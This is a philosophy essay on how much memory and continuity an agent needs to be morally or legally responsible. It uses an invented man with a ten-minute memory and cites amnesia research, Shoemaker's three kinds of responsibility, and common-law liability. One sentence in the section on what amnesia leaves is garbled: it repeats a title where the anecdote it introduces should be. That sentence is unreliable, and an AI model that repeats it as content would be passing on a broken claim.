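# How much memory and continuity an agent needs to be held responsible

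## Memory, continuity and responsibility: the basic terms

To hold someone morally responsible for an act is to regard them as deserving praise or blame for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, when we make this judgment we credit the agent with certain powers and capacities and see the act as arising from their use. Memory seems to be one of these capacities, since a person who remembered nothing could not follow a plan, keep a promise or explain what happened last week. It is harder to say how much memory an agent needs to be responsible. It is also harder to say when the agent needs it, because people act at one time, answer for the act at another, and may still be serving a sentence for it years later.

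The ten-minute man is an invented example. Since a brain injury, he can remember events only from the last ten minutes, and he can recall nothing earlier, whether from this morning or from his childhood. His intellect, character and ability to talk are unchanged. He still knows his own name, what a promise is and that insurers prosecute people who cheat them. His memory window, the stretch of recent time that he can still draw on when he acts or answers, is ten minutes long.

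A man hits his neighbour in the face five seconds after the neighbour insults him. On another day he promises to return his sister's call in an hour but never does. He also defrauds an insurer over thirty days, using a notebook to record the burglary he made up, the valuables he listed as missing, the forms he has sent and what he told the claims adjuster. Each time he opens the notebook, he reads how far he has got and takes the next step.

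The man's memory reaches back only ten minutes. That covers the blow, which took five seconds, but not the act that took an hour or the fraud that took thirty days. Yet the fraud looks like the most deliberate thing he did, which counts against holding him responsible for the blow alone.

### What amnesia takes and what it leaves

Psychologists usually divide memory into several kinds. Working memory holds a small amount of information in mind for seconds while a person uses it; the ten-minute man needs it to get to the end of a sentence. Episodic memory is memory of particular events in one's own past, distinguished by a sense of living through them again. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a tenth birthday party. Semantic memory covers facts and meanings. Procedural memory shows in skills and habits, such as riding a bicycle, rather than in recall.

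People can have semantic as well as episodic memories of their own lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017) gives the example of someone who knows of a childhood visit to the CN Tower in Toronto only because their parents described it later. The ten-minute man can likewise learn that he hit his neighbour, either from a witness or by reading it in his own handwriting. He then knows that he did it without remembering doing it, and an important question is whether that kind of knowledge is enough for him to answer for the blow.

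The same entry describes prospective memory, the ability to remember to do what one has planned. The man's prospective memory failed him over the telephone call. Glannon, in *The Neuroethics of Memory*, counts working memory and prospective memory as necessary for rational and moral agency. The man has working memory but lacks prospective memory beyond ten minutes, so if Glannon is right, it matters whether a notebook can substitute for it.

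Anterograde amnesia is the inability to form new lasting memories, and retrograde amnesia is the loss of memories from before the injury or illness that caused it. Allen (2018), in *Classic and recent advances in understanding amnesia*, explains that patients usually have some of each, and that the retrograde loss tends to be worst for the period just before the onset. Many patients retain very little after as little as thirty seconds if something distracts them.

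Patients with amnesia reliably lose episodic memory, but they almost never lose all memory. Allen reports that patients with damage to the medial temporal lobes, the most common cause of amnesia, still learn new skills. They may also keep much of their earlier factual knowledge, and they generally do well on tests of working memory, though researchers still disagree about tasks that involve relations between objects. *Memory as Social Glue* (Davidson, Drouin and colleagues, 2012) describes one such patient, D.A., who had to leave his profession after encephalitis. His IQ is 117, but he scores below the first percentile on tests of delayed recall. He is still warm and gregarious, and he uses humour to make up for what he forgets.

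Some of what remains is invisible to the patient. *The Remains of the Day in Dissociative Amnesia* retells a famous anecdote about *The Remains of the Day in Dissociative Amnesia*

Learning can outlast recall. The Swiss neuropsychiatrist Claparède shook hands with an amnesic woman while hiding a pin in his palm. The next day she refused to shake his hand but could not recall why. This is only an anecdote, but it fits Allen's account of learning without recollection. Short-term memory can also fail while long-term memory stays intact. Baddeley (2021), in *Developing the Concept of Working Memory*, points to patients with this pattern, so a person's short-term memory is a poor guide to how well they remember the past.

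The nearest real counterpart to the ten-minute man is WO, a patient whose case *Profound anterograde amnesia following routine anaesthetic and dental procedure* (Burgess and Chadalavada, 2015) describes. His amnesia began at 38, during root-canal treatment, and nobody has found a structural change in his brain that explains it. He can hold new memories for at most 90 minutes, according to the University of Leicester's *Case of memoryloss man like nothing we have ever seen before*. He knows who he is, his personality has not changed, and every day he believes it is the day of the dental appointment. Unlike most amnesic patients, he also loses new unconscious learning within hours or days. His intellect is intact, and he manages his life with an electronic diary.

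That diary makes the notebook in the fraud more plausible. *Coping with Amnesia* (1997) follows JC, who became amnesic at twenty after an aneurysm burst and built an elaborate system of external aids. Learning to use such aids takes work. The review *Memory rehabilitation* describes a nineteen-year-old with severe memory deficits whose programme included six months of intensive training. The patient learned the sections of a notebook, then how to record things in it, and only then began using it in everyday settings.

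### Three spans of time

Each of the ten-minute man's acts involves three different lengths of time. There is the time the act takes to plan and carry out, the gap between the act and the demand for an answer, and the time over which a sanction should do its work. With some invented but ordinary details filled in, they look like this:

| | Planning and doing | Gap before the demand for an answer | Sanction |
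|---|---|---|---|
| The blow | five seconds | a minute (the neighbour) or a day (the police) | an angry word, or some months in prison |
| The missed call | seconds to promise, an hour to keep the promise | until the next morning | his sister's reproach |
| The fraud | thirty days | a year, until the insurer checks its files | a prison term of a year or more |

The columns are easy to confuse. Someone who says that he cannot be to blame for the blow because he does not remember it is using a fact about the gap to settle a question about the five seconds. Someone who says that he did nothing blameworthy because punishing him would be pointless is using a claim about the sanction to settle the same question. Either conclusion might be right, but it would need an argument connecting the columns, and his forgetting alone does not provide one.

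The last column is the least straightforward, because the time a sanction needs depends on its purpose. If the purpose is to make him suffer in the knowledge of what he did, a problem arises ten minutes into his sentence, when he no longer knows why he is in a cell unless someone tells him again. If the purpose is to keep him away from insurers, his memory hardly matters. If the purpose is to deter him, the threat of punishment can work before he acts, since he still knows that fraud is a crime.

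### Responsible then and responsible now

In *Individual and Collective Responsibility*, Khoury defines the spans more exactly by attaching times to judgments of responsibility. The act happens at time *t*₁, and *t*₂ is some later time.

- **Responsibility at the time of the act** (synchronic responsibility): the extent to which the agent at *t*₁ is responsible for the act at *t*₁.
- **Responsibility over time** (diachronic responsibility): the extent to which the agent at *t*₂ is responsible for the act at *t*₁.

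The distinction between synchronic responsibility (at the time of the act) and diachronic responsibility (at a later time) is useful only because the two can differ. Khoury's example is Red, the prisoner in the film *The Shawshank Redemption*, who committed a murder as a teenager and is a kind and decent old man when the audience meets him. Khoury holds that the old man is less blameworthy for the murder than the teenager was. Khoury considers and rejects the reply that Red is just as blameworthy but that blaming him has become less fitting. The earlier paper *Synchronic and diachronic responsibility* applies the distinction to apology, forgiveness and punishment, all of which come after the act.

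Philosophers disagree about what carries responsibility from *t*₁ to *t*₂. The traditional answer, which goes back at least to Locke, is that the later person must be the same person as the earlier one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* presents this as the view that seems natural at first. Sebo (2015), in *Time-Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility*, rejects it, arguing that people could still be complicit in past acts, or open to criticism or liability for them, even if nobody were the same agent across time.

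Khoury's own answer depends on the difference between psychological connectedness and psychological continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links between mental states at two times, such as the link between a memory and the experience remembered, and it comes in degrees. Continuity is a chain of overlapping strong connections, which can join two times that share no direct link. An adult has few direct links to the two-year-old they once were, but a chain of overlapping connections runs back through the years between.

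At three o'clock, the ten-minute man remembers nothing of noon, but a chain of memories still links the two times, because at each moment in between he remembered the moments just before. In his memory, one of the two relations therefore holds without the other. The chain breaks when he sleeps, but his beliefs, desires and character last through the night, and these also connect him to his past.

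Forgetting an act later is also different from lacking control of it at the time. In the House of Lords' *Bratty v. Attorney General of Northern Ireland* (1961), a man convicted of strangling an eighteen-year-old had told the police of "a sort of a blackness", and had then described the killing step by step. His defence was automatism, the state of a person who can act but "is not conscious of what he is doing" at the time. The Lord Chancellor found no evidence of it fit to put to a jury. Lord Denning gave a spasm, a reflex and a convulsion as examples of involuntary acts.

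"I remember nothing" has at least two possible explanations. The speaker may have been unconscious, with little or nothing to store, or may have known exactly what was going on and failed to store it. An hour later, an observer may find it hard to tell which happened. The man whose memories last ten minutes knows whom he is hitting and why when he hits his neighbour, but has forgotten fifteen minutes later. People can also clearly remember movements they didn't control, such as a spasm that knocked over a glass.

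### Why no single number will do

There are good reasons to doubt that any fixed number of seconds of memory makes an agent responsible, or that any fixed number of years ends its responsibility. Even in amnesia, how long a memory lasts depends on what is being remembered and whether it can be rehearsed. Squire (2009), in *The Legacy of Patient H.M. for Neuroscience*, reports that the patient H.M. could hold a three-digit number for fifteen minutes by rehearsing it, yet lost faces and designs in under a minute, so a fixed window of ten minutes is a simplification. What a person needs to hold in mind also depends on the task. Glannon suggests that someone with amnesia might retain the details of a medical trial long enough to give informed consent to it, which is a serious decision but a fairly short one. Under the jury instructions of the California Courts (2026), the time a person spent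 considering a killing does not by itself determine whether it was premeditated, and the parallel instruction in Justia's *CALCRIM No. 601. Attempted Murder* says that someone can reach a cold, calculated decision quickly. If Khoury is right about Red, he is less to blame because he has changed, and the decades matter only because they gave him time to change.

The questions are easiest to take in the order of events, after separating three senses of "responsible". It can mean that the act reflects the agent's character (attributability), that others can fairly ask the agent for reasons (answerability), or that they may fairly resent or sanction the agent (accountability). The questions about the act itself are how much memory and planning it requires, and what the evidence shows about how much of either people with severe amnesia still have. The missed call needs separate treatment because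 the forgetting is itself the failure. After the act, the questions are whether the later agent is the one who acted, whether blame lasts once memory and character have gone, and whether a court may try and punish someone who cannot remember the crime. AI agents come last, and the questions for them are first what persists between conversations, and then who answers for an act that the agent no longer has any record of.

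## Which kind of responsibility is in question

People in the moderate to late stages of Alzheimer's disease often can't make sensible decisions about their own future, yet some are still kind. We might admire an old woman's gentleness with her nurse and still not hold her to a foolish decision about her savings. Shoemaker (2018), in *Precis for Responsibility from the Margins*, uses such patients to illustrate the mixed reaction many of us have to people with serious mental conditions. Shoemaker thinks this ambivalence is justified because a person can be responsible in one way and not in another. Most theories of responsibility instead put people with these conditions either wholly inside the community of responsible agents or, more often, wholly outside it.

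The ten-minute man's neighbour is furious with him, but when a policeman asks him a day later why he did it, he cannot answer. How much memory he needs depends on which kind of responsibility is in question, because different kinds require different things to last, and for different lengths of time.

### Character, judgment and regard

In the 1960s the philosopher P. F. Strawson proposed that we can understand responsibility by looking at emotions such as resentment and gratitude, with which we respond to each other's good or ill will. Shoemaker (2015), in *Responsibility From the Margins*, builds on this idea but divides "will" into character, judgment, and regard for others. Because we respond to each with a different pair of emotions, he concludes that there are three kinds of responsibility.

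Attributability is about character, which Shoemaker locates in a "deep self" made up of cares (emotional dispositions) and commitments (which depend on what the person judges worthwhile). We respond to character with admiration and disdain. Talbert (2016) explains in *Responsibility from the Margins*, a review of the book, that very young children may have no character in this sense. Psychopaths do have one, and we may disdain them for it even though they have great trouble seeing moral reasons.

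Answerability is about judgment. When the neighbour asks the man why he hit him, he is asking why the man did that instead of walking away. Someone with no access to any reason against hitting could not have weighed the two options, and so has nothing to answer for in this sense. The emotions most typical of answerability are regret and pride. For Shoemaker, regret is pain at having judged badly, together with an urge to judge differently in future. Onlookers feel something related when they disapprove or are disappointed.

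Accountability is about how a person regards other people, and it requires both cognitive and emotional empathy. Anger and gratitude are responses to that regard. On this account, an angry person is demanding that the offender acknowledge what he did. According to Talbert, this is why Shoemaker thinks the offender must be able to understand and meet that demand.

Shoemaker argues that none of the three requires either of the others. Many adults with mild intellectual disabilities have cares and can empathise, but their evaluative judgment is impaired, so anger at them may be fitting where criticism of their judgment isn't. Psychopaths can make some evaluative judgments but lack the empathy that accountability requires. Even someone who has all the capacities can be responsible for an act in one way but not another. If the ten-minute man hits his neighbour on a whim at odds with everything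 he cares about, he still shows a lack of regard for his neighbour, so the neighbour's anger is fitting even if disdain for the man's character is not.

### What has to last

Shoemaker states these conditions as capacities and does not specify a length of time for them, so any claim about how much memory each kind of responsibility needs is an inference from his definitions.

For attributability the inference is fairly easy. A disposition that came and went in five seconds would hardly count as a care, so cares and commitments must last much longer than a blow. They don't have to last as episodic memories, though. A man can go on loving his sister when he can't recall a single day with her, provided he still knows who she is. The ten-minute man's character survived his injury, so if he was always quick with his fists, the blow is as attributable to him as it would have been before. Attitudes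 he might have formed since the injury are harder to assess. Suppose the neighbour moved in last year. The man can't resent him for last month's noise, or at least not in a way that he could explain, and an onlooker who puts the blow down to an old grudge has probably misread it. (Claparède's patient, who refused his hand without knowing why, suggests that some hostility might build up all the same.)

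Chapter 7 of the book deals with both dementia and deprived childhoods. Another review, Abelson's *Responsibility from the Margins*, reports Shoemaker's argument that an agent's history is not part of the present quality of their will. At most, knowing the history helps us find out what someone is like now. The argument is mainly about bad upbringings, and applying it to forgetting is a further step. If it does apply, a woman with dementia who has forgotten the life that made her kind is no less kind for having forgotten it.

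Shoemaker says only that Alzheimer's patients seem unable to make good decisions about their futures but may still be kind. In terms of his three kinds of responsibility, this looks like attributability without much answerability, although kindness to a particular nurse could also be a form of regard, which would make gratitude fitting too. *Disordered, Disabled, Disregarded, Dismissed* (Shoemaker 2022) lists dementia of various degrees among the conditions for which people commonly exempt others from accountability in some areas of life. Shoemaker describes this practice but thinks it does serious moral harm, because it cuts the exempted people off from fellow-feeling and recognition. He mentions reports by husbands and wives that their love faded once their spouse had Alzheimer's.

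Alzheimer's patients are a poor guide to the ten-minute man, because the disease damages judgment as well as memory. In the early stages of behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia, memory is often fairly good but conduct still deteriorates. Darby, Edersheim and Price point out in *What Patients With Behavioral-Variant Frontotemporal Dementia Can Teach Us About Moral Responsibility* that these patients behave immorally even though they can say that what they are doing is wrong. So a good memory doesn't guarantee responsibility, and knowing the rules may not either. *Demented patients and the quandaries of identity* treats the capacity to judge right and wrong as a condition of responsibility, but the capacity to act on that judgment as only "possibly" one.

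To be answerable for an act, an agent must have access to the reasons for and against it while deciding. For the blow, that takes a few seconds of working memory and the long-term knowledge that punches hurt. For the fraud, he relies on his notebook. Whenever he sits down to post another form, he can read there the main reason not to, which is that he made up the burglary. If the notebook listed the missing valuables but left out that he had invented the theft, he might post the form in good faith.

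Accountability requires memory both during an act and afterwards. Shoemaker describes regard as at its core more like perception than judgment, so the man needs only a present grasp of other people's claims while he acts. He has that, since he knows that he is about to hurt someone. Acknowledging the blow comes later and requires memory that lasts longer. If the neighbour shouts at him a minute afterwards, he will know why. The next day, somebody must tell him what he did before he can be sorry and apologise sincerely, and ten minutes later he will have forgotten both the blow and the apology.

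Talbert doubts that all moral anger needs a listener. We are angry at the dead, who will never acknowledge anything, and at committed Mafiosi, from whom we expect no remorse. If some anger simply responds to cruelty, the neighbour's anger may remain fitting after the man has forgotten. It may also remain fitting on Shoemaker's stricter account, which requires the capacity to understand the demand. The man has that capacity and lacks only information, which anyone who saw the blow can supply.

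### Answering for an act one has forgotten

Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argues against an earlier version of Shoemaker's theory that he has split one thing into three. To be morally responsible for something, in her view, is to be open in principle to a demand to justify it. Such a demand makes sense only for things that reflect a person's judgments about reasons, which is why nobody is responsible for being short. (Labels vary from writer to writer. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* lists Smith among those who think attributability is the only kind, but her own word for it is answerability.)

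Smith holds that an act is attributable to someone, in any sense that involves responsibility, only if they are also answerable for it. She imagines someone calling Joe a coward for not visiting a friend in hospital, then taking the word back on hearing that Joe has severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. Smith infers that we apply words like "coward" only to people we think are answerable for the attitudes behind their behaviour.

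Shoemaker uses two stories about a married couple to separate answerability from accountability. In one, George gives Martha carnations every anniversary despite her hints that she would like something else, and she is quietly disappointed. In the other, she discovers his affairs and swings a golf club at him. Smith thinks the stories show two failures, one much worse than the other, rather than two kinds of responsibility. She changes the carnation story so that Martha loses patience and asks George with open resentment why he bothers. Neither George nor what he did has changed, so it would be odd if Martha's outburst made him responsible in a new sense. This is a good argument against sorting kinds of responsibility by how the victim reacts. It has less force against the theory in Shoemaker's 2015 book, which bases each kind on a separate capacity of the agent.

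If Smith is right, though, responsibility depends on answerability, and a man who can't say why he acted seems a hard case. Smith says in a footnote that the agent need not remember the reasons. It is enough that the agent took some reasons to justify the act, and that it is "reasonable to expect the agent to defend them". The man meets the first condition on the day after the blow, because he took an insult as a reason to hit someone. The second is less clear, since it might seem unreasonable to expect a defence from a man who has no idea that he hit anyone. But Smith also writes that what matters is whether the thing is of a sort for which demanding a defence would make sense, and a deliberate punch certainly is. On that reading, he remains answerable for the blow however little he remembers.

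Shoemaker's view suggests the opposite. *Answerability without Answers* (Hubbs, 2013) quotes his claim that demanding justification presupposes an agent who is capable, "as he is", of giving reasons. Shoemaker was thinking of people such as a mother who still cares for her serial-killer son although she judges him worthless. He was not discussing amnesia. If the principle also applied to memory, the ten-minute man would stop being answerable after about ten minutes, at least until somebody told him what he had done.

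Hubbs takes Smith's side and argues that people can be answerable even when they have no answer. He draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who observed that "Why?" can be an appropriate question even when the answer is that there is no answer. A person can still reject the question by showing that he didn't know he was doing the thing. Anscombe's example is a man who pumps water into a house, unaware that someone has poisoned the water. If we ask him why he is poisoning the household, he can fairly reply that he didn't know he was. The same reply wouldn't work for the ten-minute man a day after the blow, because he knew whom he was hitting at the time and forgot only afterwards.

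He can also answer for himself more fully than it first appears. Once a witness has described the insult and the blow, he can say whether he thinks an insult justifies a punch, and he knows himself well enough to guess that the insult set him off. He can't confirm the guess from memory, but people with ordinary memories may not be much more reliable about why they acted. Smith discusses work by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues that people often reach a moral verdict first and find reasons for it later. The neighbour mostly wants to hear the man defend the blow or disown it, and he can do either. The fraud is harder to answer for, because nobody else witnessed his motive, and if he never wrote down why he wanted the money, nobody can tell him.

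### What the law requires

Smith allows that legal punishment may have extra conditions, and that these would be conditions of legal responsibility, which is separate from moral responsibility. The common law recognises several kinds of liability, which differ a good deal in what a claimant or prosecutor must show about the defendant's mind.

Most serious crimes require a guilty mind (*mens rea*). The prosecution must prove, for example, that the defendant intended the harm, knew that a statement was false, or knowingly took a risk. He must have been in that state of mind when he acted. The man needs to hold his intention for only a few seconds to strike the blow. To commit the fraud, he must know that his claim is false when he makes it, and he does, because he has just read in his notebook that it is. Neither crime's definition requires him to remember the act at his trial, although his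 memory may affect what the prosecution can prove and whether the trial is fair.

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. Courts compare what the defendant did with what a reasonable person would have done in the circumstances, so someone can be negligent without having thought of the danger. In civil cases, common-law courts have generally been reluctant to lower the standard for an adult with a mental impairment. A bad memory may even count against someone who knew about it and took no precautions.

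Under strict liability, the claimant or prosecutor does not have to show fault. Manufacturers are often liable for injuries from defective products however careful they were, and in many countries a driver who breaks the speed limit is liable even if they had forgotten what it was. The defendant's memory hardly matters in such cases, although someone still has to establish who was driving.

To make a contract, a person needs to understand roughly what he is agreeing to when he agrees. The terms then bind him whether or not he remembers them, so forgetting that a payment is due is no defence to a claim for the money. The ten-minute man could probably buy a train ticket as validly as anyone. Many people with good memories sign insurance policies they haven't read, but it is less clear that he could validly agree to a long one if he had forgotten the first page by the time he reached the last.

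The same facts can lead to different results under these rules. Suppose the man had used the worse notebook and claimed for the burglary, honestly believing it had happened. He would lack the guilty mind that fraud requires. But because there was no burglary, the insurer could still refuse the claim and could normally recover anything it had paid by mistake.

### Promises and offices

When the man tells his sister at four o'clock that he will ring her at five, he becomes responsible for something that hasn't happened yet, though he has done nothing blameworthy. *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, a paper on doctors who use AI tools, sets Shoemaker's three kinds of responsibility beside a list by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci that includes this kind, which they call active responsibility. It is roughly the responsibility for making sure that something goes as it should.

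Most people rely on prospective memory to remember at five o'clock what they committed to at four. The ten-minute man needs a substitute that both preserves what he is to do and brings it to his attention at the right moment. An electronic diary like WO's can do both. A notebook in a drawer wouldn't alert him when the time came, and if he set an alarm with no message, he wouldn't know what it was for.

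A man who promised to ring his sister doesn't need to remember making the promise, but he does need to know that he made it. If his diary entry is just "ring sister, 5 pm", he may take it for a pleasant idea and put it off because he is tired. If he has added "promised", he will see the call as an obligation, since he still knows what a promise is.

An office, such as treasurer of a club or guardian of a child, lasts for months or years and brings duties that nobody could list at the start. Institutions already allow for officers who forget or leave, which is why treasurers keep accounts and committees keep minutes. The ten-minute man could perhaps approve single payments if the accounts were good. He would be much less likely to notice that a supplier has been overcharging since the spring, unless the accounts showed the old and new prices side by side. He would make a worse guardian than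 treasurer, because much of what a guardian has to know about a child is never written down.

If the man forgets the promise before five o'clock and nothing reminds him, he will break it, whereas forgetting the blow doesn't change the fact that he struck it. Whether he is to blame for breaking the promise depends partly on whether he made it without any means of keeping it.

The kinds of responsibility apply to the ten-minute man as follows. The spans for the three moral kinds are inferences from Shoemaker's definitions, and he might not accept all of them.

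| Kind | What must last, and how long | Memory it needs | The blow | The missed call | The fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Cares and commitments, for much longer than a brief act | Lasting dispositions and semantic memory; no episodic memory | Yes, if it reflects his temper and not a whim | Doubtful: the lapse may show only his injury | Yes, if dishonesty is in his character |
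| Answerability | Reasons for and against, while he decides; perhaps also when someone asks | Working and semantic memory; later, episodic memory or a record | Yes at the time; disputed a day later | Yes for promising; doubtful for the lapse | Yes, while he can read that the claim is false; disputed a year later |
| Accountability | A grasp of others' claims during the act; then long enough to acknowledge it | Working and semantic memory; later, a reminder of the act | Yes | Only if he was careless of his sister when he promised | Yes |
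| Crime with a guilty mind | Intention or knowledge, at the time of the act | Working memory; for a long plan, a record | Yes, within five seconds | No crime | Yes, each time he knowingly makes a false claim |
| Negligence | No particular state of mind | None as a condition | Not the issue: he meant to do it | No legal duty to ring | Not the issue: he meant to do it |
| Strict liability | No particular state of mind | None | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply: fraud needs a guilty mind |
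| Contract | Understanding, while he agrees; then the terms, until both sides have performed | Working and semantic memory at the agreement; a document later | No contract | Normally no contract between brother and sister | The insurer can refuse the claim or recover its money |
| Promise or office | The commitment, until it is due | Prospective memory, or a reminder that reaches him in time | No promise | One hour, and nothing carried it | No promise to defraud, but the notebook carries the plan for thirty days |

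## How much memory and planning an act requires

The blow took five seconds and the man's memory lasts ten minutes, so he could keep the whole act in mind as he did it. But some philosophers think a responsible agent is someone who makes plans, sticks to them, and can picture himself in the past and the future. On this view, if the man has lost those abilities, he may be less responsible for everything he does, even acts that take seconds. Other philosophers ask only whether, at the time, he could recognise and respond to the reasons against hitting his neighbour.

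### Plans and mental time travel

Bratman (1997), in *Responsibility and Planning*, asks how being responsible is connected with being a planner. People often settle on a rough plan in advance, fill in the details as they go and carry it out when the time comes. Many acts make sense only as parts of such plans. Bratman notes that nobody will understand why he is typing a particular sentence without seeing it as part of something larger. The same is true of the ten-minute man when he posts a claim form.

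Bratman concludes that an act's place in a plan can affect how culpable the agent is for it, because it can reveal something about the quality of his will. A man who posts a false form as the fourth step of a scheme seems worse than one who exaggerates a claim on impulse. Bratman also concludes that a general inability to plan can exempt someone, "to some extent", from normal judgments of responsibility. He takes from Strawson the idea that resentment and gratitude belong to ordinary relationships, and he argues that planning has a normal role in those relationships. This is somewhat plausible, since the ten-minute man can't arrange to meet a friend next week without his diary. But a person who is very bad at making plans can still know not to hit anyone, and Bratman's qualification "to some extent" is compatible with blaming him if he does.

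In *Mental time travel, dynamic evaluation, and moral agency* (2017), Philip Gerrans and Jeanette Kennett argue that agency depends on mental time travel, the ability to simulate alternative pasts and futures. This demand is harder for people with amnesia to meet. Mental time travel includes episodic memory and episodic future thinking, which is imagining oneself in a particular future event. It requires sampling how each outcome would feel as well as knowing facts about the future. They argue that someone who can't "feel the future" has less of a self to project into it and is compromised as an agent, though the loss can be a matter of degree.

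In *Autonoesis and Moral Agency*, Gerrans and Kennett (2019) imagine a judge with episodic amnesia who still knows the law and reasons well. If the same dispute came before her twice, she would decide it correctly both times without remembering the first. Many people would call her a competent judge. Then she wakes up in Malaysia and asks where her family is. Somebody explains that she decided to get divorced, give her money to her children and move abroad. She understands the explanation but has no sense that the decision was hers. Gerrans and Kennett think that a person whose self-knowledge is entirely second-hand like this is compromised as an agent.

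The example is persuasive about the move to Malaysia, but much less so about what the judge does in a single morning. If a litigant offered her cash and she took it, knowing what it was for, it's hard to see how her detachment from last year's divorce would make her less corrupt. Gerrans and Kennett are asking whether she is a full moral agent, and someone who isn't might still be fully to blame for taking a bribe.

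Kennett has also argued that people who aren't bound by any coherent principles, plans or commitments fall below the threshold for accountable agency. That argument would apply to the bribe as well. In *Metaethics and Mental Time Travel*, Fileva and Tresan reply that acting on principle does require being aware of whether one's past acts and future options fit one's principles, but doesn't require reliving or pre-living anything. The ten-minute man can know that he disapproves of violence, and that punching his neighbour would be violent, without picturing himself last year or the neighbour's bruised face tomorrow.

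The evidence from patients is thin. In a 2010 paper, Gerrans and Kennett pointed to a woman with amnesia who could no longer do her job. When she sat in her supervisor's chair and played that role, she sensibly recommended a disability pension for herself. Back in her own chair, she insisted that she would return to work and be back to normal within a year or two. Gerrans and Kennett saw a gap between what she knew about herself from an outside perspective and what she could judge from her own. Fileva and Tresan see wishful thinking, which seems the simpler explanation, since plenty of people with good memories fail to follow advice they would give others.

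### An argument about psychopaths, step by step

Neil Levy connects mental time travel more directly with blame. Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, argues that some psychopaths deserve much less blame than other people would for the same violence. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. How much blame someone deserves for an act depends partly on its moral content, which is fixed by what they intend and which relevant facts they are aware of.
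2. Harming a person is bad in a distinctive way, because it interferes with the plans and projects by which that person shapes a life.
3. Someone can intend this harm, or knowingly disregard it, only if they understand what it is to have such plans and projects.
4. Someone who is badly impaired in mental time travel doesn't properly understand this.
5. Some psychopaths are badly impaired in mental time travel.
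6. So when those psychopaths harm people, their acts have less moral content and they deserve less blame.

If the argument works for psychopaths, it might also work for people with amnesia. We would only have to replace the fifth premise with one about them.

Levy openly assumes the first premise without defending it. It is plausible in simple cases, since we wouldn't blame a man for murder if he thought he was shooting at a dummy. But some philosophers blame psychopaths for showing complete disregard for others, and on that approach, failing to understand what a victim loses might do little to excuse the offender.

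The second premise also rests on an account of persons that Levy takes from elsewhere. That account explains well why killing someone is so serious, but it explains less about why punching someone in the face is wrong. A punch is wrong mostly because it hurts and humiliates the victim, and its effect on the victim's projects may only be a missed day at work. Levy accepts that psychopaths can intend to cause distress, much as other people can intend to distress an animal. So even if everything else in the argument is right, the ten-minute man could still be to blame for causing pain.

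The third premise looks fairly safe, because nobody can knowingly disregard a consideration they can't grasp. Levy mentions a psychopath who said that the man he had murdered had "learned a hard lesson about life". The remark is chilling partly because the murderer seems not to have noticed that his victim was no longer alive to apply the lesson.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful one for people with amnesia. Levy writes only that someone who cannot travel mentally in time "very probably" has an impaired grasp of what it is to be a person. That may be true of someone who never had the ability, but the ten-minute man had it for decades before his injury, and he has kept his general knowledge. He can know that his neighbour has a job and a holiday booked in the same way that he knows Paris is in France.

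Fileva and Tresan's main counterexample is H.M., the amnesic patient who could rehearse a three-digit number for fifteen minutes. H.M. had once dreamed of being a neurosurgeon, but he said he couldn't have become one because blood might spurt onto his glasses and make him injure the patient. He was also glad that what his own surgeon learned from him had helped others. This evidence comes from a researcher's recollections of conversations, not from a test of moral judgment, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that he couldn't understand how an injury might matter to somebody's future.

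Levy supports the fifth premise partly with work by Kennett and Steve Matthews and partly with case reports. One imprisoned psychopath planned to become a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect, but had no qualifications for any of these jobs. Two studies found that psychopaths remember emotional material worse than other people do, though Levy grants that the cause may be their emotions rather than their memory. They may also be able to picture the future well but not care about it. Levy limits the argument to lower-functioning psychopaths, since others carry out long-term plans, and concludes that blame should lessen only to the extent that the impairment reduces an act's moral content.

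The ten-minute man's injury has certainly damaged his episodic memory. Levy notes that remembering and imagining the future probably use much the same network in the brain, so there is reason to suspect that the man has trouble with both, but only tests of actual patients can settle how much. Even if he can't picture next month at all, he understands enough about other people's lives to know what he is doing to his neighbour. The argument might justify blaming him slightly less for the blow, but it gives little support to excusing him.

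### Responding to reasons at the time

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza offer the best-known version of the more modest view in *Moral Responsibility for Actions* (1998). They hold that a responsible agent needs "guidance control", which means that the act must come from a process that is the agent's own and that responds to reasons. They call this process a "mechanism", and it can be ordinary deliberation, a habit or another unreflective way of acting. They divide responding to reasons into recognising what reasons there are and reacting to them by choosing accordingly. They are stricter about recognition than about reaction, since people often see why they shouldn't do something and do it anyway.

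To apply the test, we keep the process that led to the blow the same and imagine different reasons against it. Suppose that a police officer had been standing next to the neighbour, or that the neighbour had been holding a baby. We ask whether the angry man would have seen this as a reason not to hit the neighbour, and whether he would have held back in at least some of these situations. If he would have held back only with a gun to his head, he isn't responsive enough. But he doesn't have to be so responsive that he would always do what he had most reason to do. Fischer and Ravizza choose a standard between these two, which they call moderate reasons-responsiveness.

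They also want the agent to recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern. If a man saw the presence of one police officer as a reason to hold back, but not the presence of three, we'd wonder whether he understood what police officers do. The ten-minute man meets this requirement. As with answerability, working and semantic memory are enough, and he doesn't need to recall any event from before the insult.

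Some thought about the future does seem necessary, because a person who hits someone has to expect the fist to land. Marques (2018), in *Does moral responsibility require mental time travel?*, argues that for most acts it is enough to look ahead implicitly. Her example is a driver who sees traffic on her usual route, feels a little annoyed and takes another road. Past experience has left her with a feeling about the road, and that feeling guides her choice without her picturing herself in the jam or listing the advantages of each route. Marques thinks that people use explicit mental time travel when they form an intention for later, such as to go to the beach next weekend.

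If Marques is right, the blow requires very little memory or planning. A man already throwing a punch intends to act now, and his only foresight may be a feeling about the likely result. It helps if he learned that feeling before his injury. The fraud seems to require more, because he has to intend today what he will do in two weeks.

### Whether capacities have to last

This modest view sets no minimum length of time, but it may assume one, because a pattern of responses sounds like something that takes a while to exist. We usually learn whether people respond to reasons by watching them over months, and nobody could observe the whole pattern in five seconds.

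The capacity that responsibility requires may not itself have to last. A vase can be fragile even if it breaks the moment after someone makes it. Fileva and Tresan allow that a disposition might exist at a single instant so long as nothing triggers it, and Fischer and Ravizza's pattern consists largely of what the agent would do in circumstances that never arise. *The 'intelligent' Capacitarian approach to responsible agency* agrees that responsible people need a capacity to understand moral reasons and be moved by them, but the chapter's abstract says that modeling this capacity on the dispositions of objects faces a fatal normative objection.

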